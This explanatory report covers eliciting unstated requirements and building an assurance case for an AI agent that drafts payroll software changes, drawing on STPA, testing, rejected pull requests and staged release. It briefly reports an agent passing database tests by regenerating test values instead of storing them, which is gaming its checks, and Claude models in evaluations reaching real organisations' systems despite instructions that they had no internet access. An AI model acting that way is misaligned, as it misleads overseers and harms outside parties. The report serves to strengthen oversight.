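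Interviews are the obvious way to start. *Techniques for Requirements Elicitation* (Goguen and Linde, 1993) compares them with questionnaires and several ways of analysing how people talk and interact. In lecture notes that draw on that paper, Easterbrook (2004) recommends interviews for learning about feelings and goals as well as facts. But people struggle to describe what they do automatically. His example of an unanswerable question is "how do you tie your shoelaces?" People may also invent tidy reasons for such actions afterwards.

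Watching people work can reveal some of the requirements they don't state. Suppose a payroll clerk checks each month's report by laying it next to the previous month's and running a ruler down both. The rows have to be in the same order, but the clerk never mentions this because the order has never changed. An agent could produce the report faster by dropping the sorting step and still pass every test. An hour at the clerk's desk would reveal the requirement if the clerk happened to be checking a report at the time. *Knowns and Unknowns* (2023), a report on observing maritime surveyors, acknowledges this reliance on luck and notes that few studies have evaluated observation as a method. Observation is also poor at finding needs that arise once a year.

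For AI systems, researchers have mostly asked people about their work rather than watched them do it. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* used two interviews with the operator and project records to find out where humans had control when agents both wrote and reviewed the code. The records are important because people can misremember working with an agent. Developers in METR's study, for example, wrongly believed that AI had made them faster.

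Hazard analysis begins with the harm and works backwards. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a form of hazard analysis that looks for unsafe interactions even when no component has failed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to identify the losses and hazards, diagram who controls what, look for unsafe control actions, and work out what could cause them. An unsafe control action is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context and worst-case environment.

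Take the third of these steps. The hazard is that employees receive the wrong pay. The control action is recalculating pay for past months, which the agent could start with one command after a backdated pay rise. STPA considers four ways in which this could be unsafe:

| Type of unsafe action | Payroll example | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Not doing it | A backdated rise takes effect without a recalculation, so employees stay underpaid | Every backdated rise requires a recalculation before the next payday |
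| Doing it | The agent recalculates a month that a clerk has already corrected by hand, and employees get the money twice | The agent must not recalculate months with manual corrections |
| Doing it too early, too late or out of order | The agent recalculates after the clerk has approved the payments but before they go to the bank | No recalculation between approval and payment |
| Stopping too soon or continuing too long | The recalculation stops after 1,400 of 2,000 employees | A recalculation must finish for everyone or leave all records unchanged |

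None of these rules was in the company's specification, and the last three would be hard to discover with a suite that tests one change at a time. Leveson and Thomas call the four categories "provably complete" and say that STPA can find "unknown unknowns" early. Even if the categories are complete, the list of contexts isn't, and someone in the room still has to know that clerks correct some months by hand. The handbook also reports that STPA found more problems than older methods in every comparison, but for information on some of those comparisons it refers readers to presentations at the method's own workshops.

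Several researchers have applied STPA to AI. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) identifies possible losses by asking what each person affected by an agent values. In its example, an agent resolving a calendar conflict moves a work meeting to make room for a user's appointment at a sexual health clinic and reveals the reason in its email to colleagues. Asking what the user values would have produced an unstated privacy requirement.

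*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that helps with hazard analysis. The hazards include a model call that the tool never logs and a report emailed with unresolved errors. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) identifies eight hazards for advanced AI, including safeguards that don't match the deployed model's real abilities or autonomy. The payroll company could face this hazard the day after an upgrade.

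Exploratory testing, a term that the software tester Cem Kaner coined in the 1980s, means designing each test based on the result of the last one. A tester might enter an employee who has two jobs, then one who leaves and returns in the same month, and follow up anything that looks odd. This is good at finding strange behaviour that no specification covers. It doesn't give a failure rate, because the tester isn't sampling typical inputs. The tester may also fail to recognise a wrong pension contribution.

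*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal et al., 2026) describes a fault that this kind of testing should catch quickly. An agent assigned to speed up a simple database made it about six times as fast, and the database passed every correctness test. However, it didn't store the test values. They were predictable, so the database regenerated them whenever a test read them. The requirements didn't state that a database must keep whatever its users put in, because this had seemed too obvious to write down. A tester would have found the fault by saving an arbitrary word, such as "banana", and trying to retrieve it.

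Rejected work is another easy source of unstated requirements. The payroll developers rejected 30 of the 100 passing changes, and each rejection may reflect an unwritten rule. If they rejected eight because the agent wrote a tax rate directly into the code, the company can add a rule against this to the agent's instructions and the suite. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) found reasons that apply only to agents, such as lacking access to private information that the task required. A payroll agent would have this problem if only the personnel department could open the folder containing the pay agreements.

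But the reasons for rejection are often missing from the record. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejected changes and attributed 35.7% to failures by the agent and 31.2% to other causes. The remaining 33.1% had no identifiable reason. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 600 rejected changes and found that the most common pattern was that no person had meaningfully engaged with the change. The payroll company can avoid this by requiring reviewers to write a one-line reason for each rejection. Even then, it can't use rejections to find faults that the reviewers also missed.

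Complaints and incidents reveal needs that everyone overlooked, but only after someone has been harmed. Visible harms are also more likely to be reported. An employee underpaid by £200 will probably call, while one overpaid by £200 may not, and hardly anyone will notice a missing pension contribution. Such reports are a poor basis for comparing systems, as Lin and colleagues argued about self-driving cars, but the company needs them mainly to detect problems.

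AI developers have found unstated requirements this way. Krentsel and colleagues discuss a review of 141,006 evaluation runs of Claude models. In three runs, the models reached the internet through a misconfigured test environment, although their instructions said there was no internet access. They got into real organisations' systems and treated them as part of the exercise. Nobody had required the models to stop and alert someone when their surroundings contradicted their instructions. The problem occurred in about one run in 47,000, so it would almost certainly not have appeared in a suite of 400 tasks.

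### If nobody can list the unknown requirements

However many of these methods the company uses, it can't know that it has found every unstated requirement. Krentsel and colleagues argue that, in an open and changing world, nobody can generally certify that written requirements capture everything the responsible people want. People often find it easier to judge a particular case than to state the rule behind their judgment. They also discover new wishes over time. For example, a company might see an agent process its first four-figure refund and only then realise that it wants a person to approve large ones. A model trained to predict people's judgments wouldn't solve this, since it could match every past judgment and still get a new case wrong.

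Certainty is possible for narrow properties. A circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers has only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, so a tester can check them all. But correct sums don't establish the circuit's speed or power consumption, and payroll has far more possible inputs and requirements.

Some requirements don't exist yet. Easterbrook points out that a new system changes the problem it was meant to solve. If the agent makes changes easier, the payroll office may start asking for 900 a year instead of 400. The reviewers would then have less time for each change, and a 1% fault rate would mean nine faulty changes a year.

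The objection is correct, so the board should distrust any case that claims to list every requirement. But the company can keep the damage from violating an unknown requirement small until someone discovers it.

The simplest way is to limit what the agent can do. Doshi and colleagues propose four kinds of rule, which software outside the agent would enforce. For payroll, they might be:

- **Always blocked:** the live database, the payment file for the bank, and the internet
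- **Always required:** a full comparison of old and new payslips after every change
- **Allowed without asking:** reading the code and running tests on invented employees
- **Allowed after confirmation:** adding an outside software package or editing a tax table

An agent that can't reach the payment file can't damage it, even in ways no one foresaw. Where practical, blocking access is better than requiring a developer's approval, since developers approve requests so readily. But limits on the agent don't help once a developer has released a faulty change, because the payroll software itself has to be able to pay people.

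The company can reduce that risk with a staged release. Krentsel and colleagues suggest moving from simulation to a shadow trial, then to a small group of users, and then gradually to everyone. The payroll company could use new code to pay 50 employees in the first month, 500 in the second and all 2,000 in the third. A fault that affects everybody would then reach only 50 people before someone could stop it. But if a fault affects 20 of the 2,000, such as those with two jobs, a random group of 50 has only about a 40% chance of including any of them. A random group of 500 would almost certainly include at least one. The company should therefore put as many unusual cases as possible in the first group.

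A staged release needs stopping rules that the company sets before anyone is under pressure to explain away a bad result. One rule could pause the agent if the reviewers accept 20 or fewer of 40 consecutive passing changes, which would take five to six weeks to accumulate. If the acceptance rate is still 70%, a given batch of 40 has about a 0.6% chance of triggering the rule. If the rate has fallen to 50%, the chance is 56%. A sudden rise to 95% should also prompt a check with planted faults, because the reviewers may have stopped reading the changes.

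Each month without a wrong payment then adds to the evidence. After a year of these, the company would have 700 clean changes, including the shadow trial, and could claim a fault rate below about 0.43%, or 1.7 faulty changes a year. It can update this bound every month without making it less reliable. If the true rate is *p*, the bound 3/*n* is too low only when *n* is above 3/*p*, and the chance of reaching that many changes without a fault is about 5%. This reasoning no longer holds if the company restarts the count after each fault.

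Monitoring can catch faults before they cause wrong payments. Before each release, a clerk lists whose pay should change and by how much. The old and new code then calculate the same month's pay for all 2,000 employees, and any unexpected difference blocks the release. This catches violations of requirements nobody has thought of, as long as the violation changes somebody's pay that month. Krentsel and colleagues warn that monitors built from the same requirements as the software may share its omissions, so the company also needs an independent source of evidence, such as a direct line for employees' questions. Someone should also read the agent's logs. Only 20% of the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed logged or audited agents' actions.

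The ability to undo mistakes is valuable but limited in payroll. Developers can restore old code in minutes, but that doesn't undo an employee's missed rent payment. The Auditor General of Canada's *Opportunity to address risks before launching the government’s new pay system* reports that 233,653 pay transactions were still in the backlog in September 2025, nine years after Phoenix launched, and that 7% of them were more than six years old.

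The company should therefore wait a day between calculating pay and sending it to the bank, and keep cash ready for anyone who is underpaid. It should also practise going back to the old code. Nobody tested Phoenix's contingency plan, and in all but one of its scenarios the system would keep running while staff fixed the problems.

These measures work best for harm that someone notices quickly. If a change slightly reduces the pension contributions of part-time staff, and the clerk compares only take-home pay, the error could go unnoticed until someone retires. The company can compare every figure on the payslip, but there may be other harms of this kind, which it can address only by claiming less in its assurance case.

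### The decision and what would reverse it

The evidence supports this narrower claim:

> For twelve months from January, version 7 of the agent can draft changes to the payroll software for experienced payroll developers. About 65% of requests should yield an acceptable draft. No wrong payment occurred in 300 shadow changes, so it is unlikely that more than about 1% of changes would cause one.

On this basis, the company can reasonably approve a limited trial but not the original plan. For the first three months, the agent works only on reports and screens, and the company randomly assigns requests to measure whether the agent saves time. If it doesn't, the trial ends, since there would be no benefit to justify the risk. If it does, the agent may also draft changes to pay rules, with the blocked actions, payslip comparisons and staged release described above. The board has to accept explicitly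 that there could be up to about four faulty changes a year without these extra checks, and that nobody has measured how many the checks would catch.

Krentsel and colleagues recommend that an assurance argument name its owners and the conditions that would invalidate it. For the payroll trial, these would be:

| Event | What stops | What the company needs before resuming |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's change leads to a wrong payment | All the agent's changes to pay rules | Corrected pay for everyone affected, an explanation of the fault, and a new bound that counts it |
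| Someone changes the model, its instructions, its tools or its permissions | All use on real requests | A new run of the suite, a new review sample and a new shadow trial |
| Reviewers accept 20 or fewer of 40 passing changes | New requests to the agent | A review of the reasons for rejection |
| The agent attempts a blocked action | All use | An explanation based on the logs, and a check for similar attempts |
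| Requests rise well above 400 a year, or experienced reviewers leave | Changes to pay rules | Evidence that reviewers still catch planted faults |
| The company takes on staff with a new kind of contract | Changes that affect them | Shadow payslips for those staff |
| Twelve months pass | All use | A new decision |

The second event may be outside the company's control. Lee and colleagues note that suppliers can update models without notice. Another shadow trial would take nine months at the normal pace, but the company could shorten it by rerunning old requests if the developers have time to review the results. Before it signs the contract, the company should settle how much notice it will get of any update.

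The payroll manager should be able to stop the agent without the agreement of whoever is responsible for the project's budget or schedule. In June 2015 Phoenix's executives cancelled the planned pilot because the system had major defects and rescheduling the pilot would have delayed the launch, and they went on to launch on time without one.
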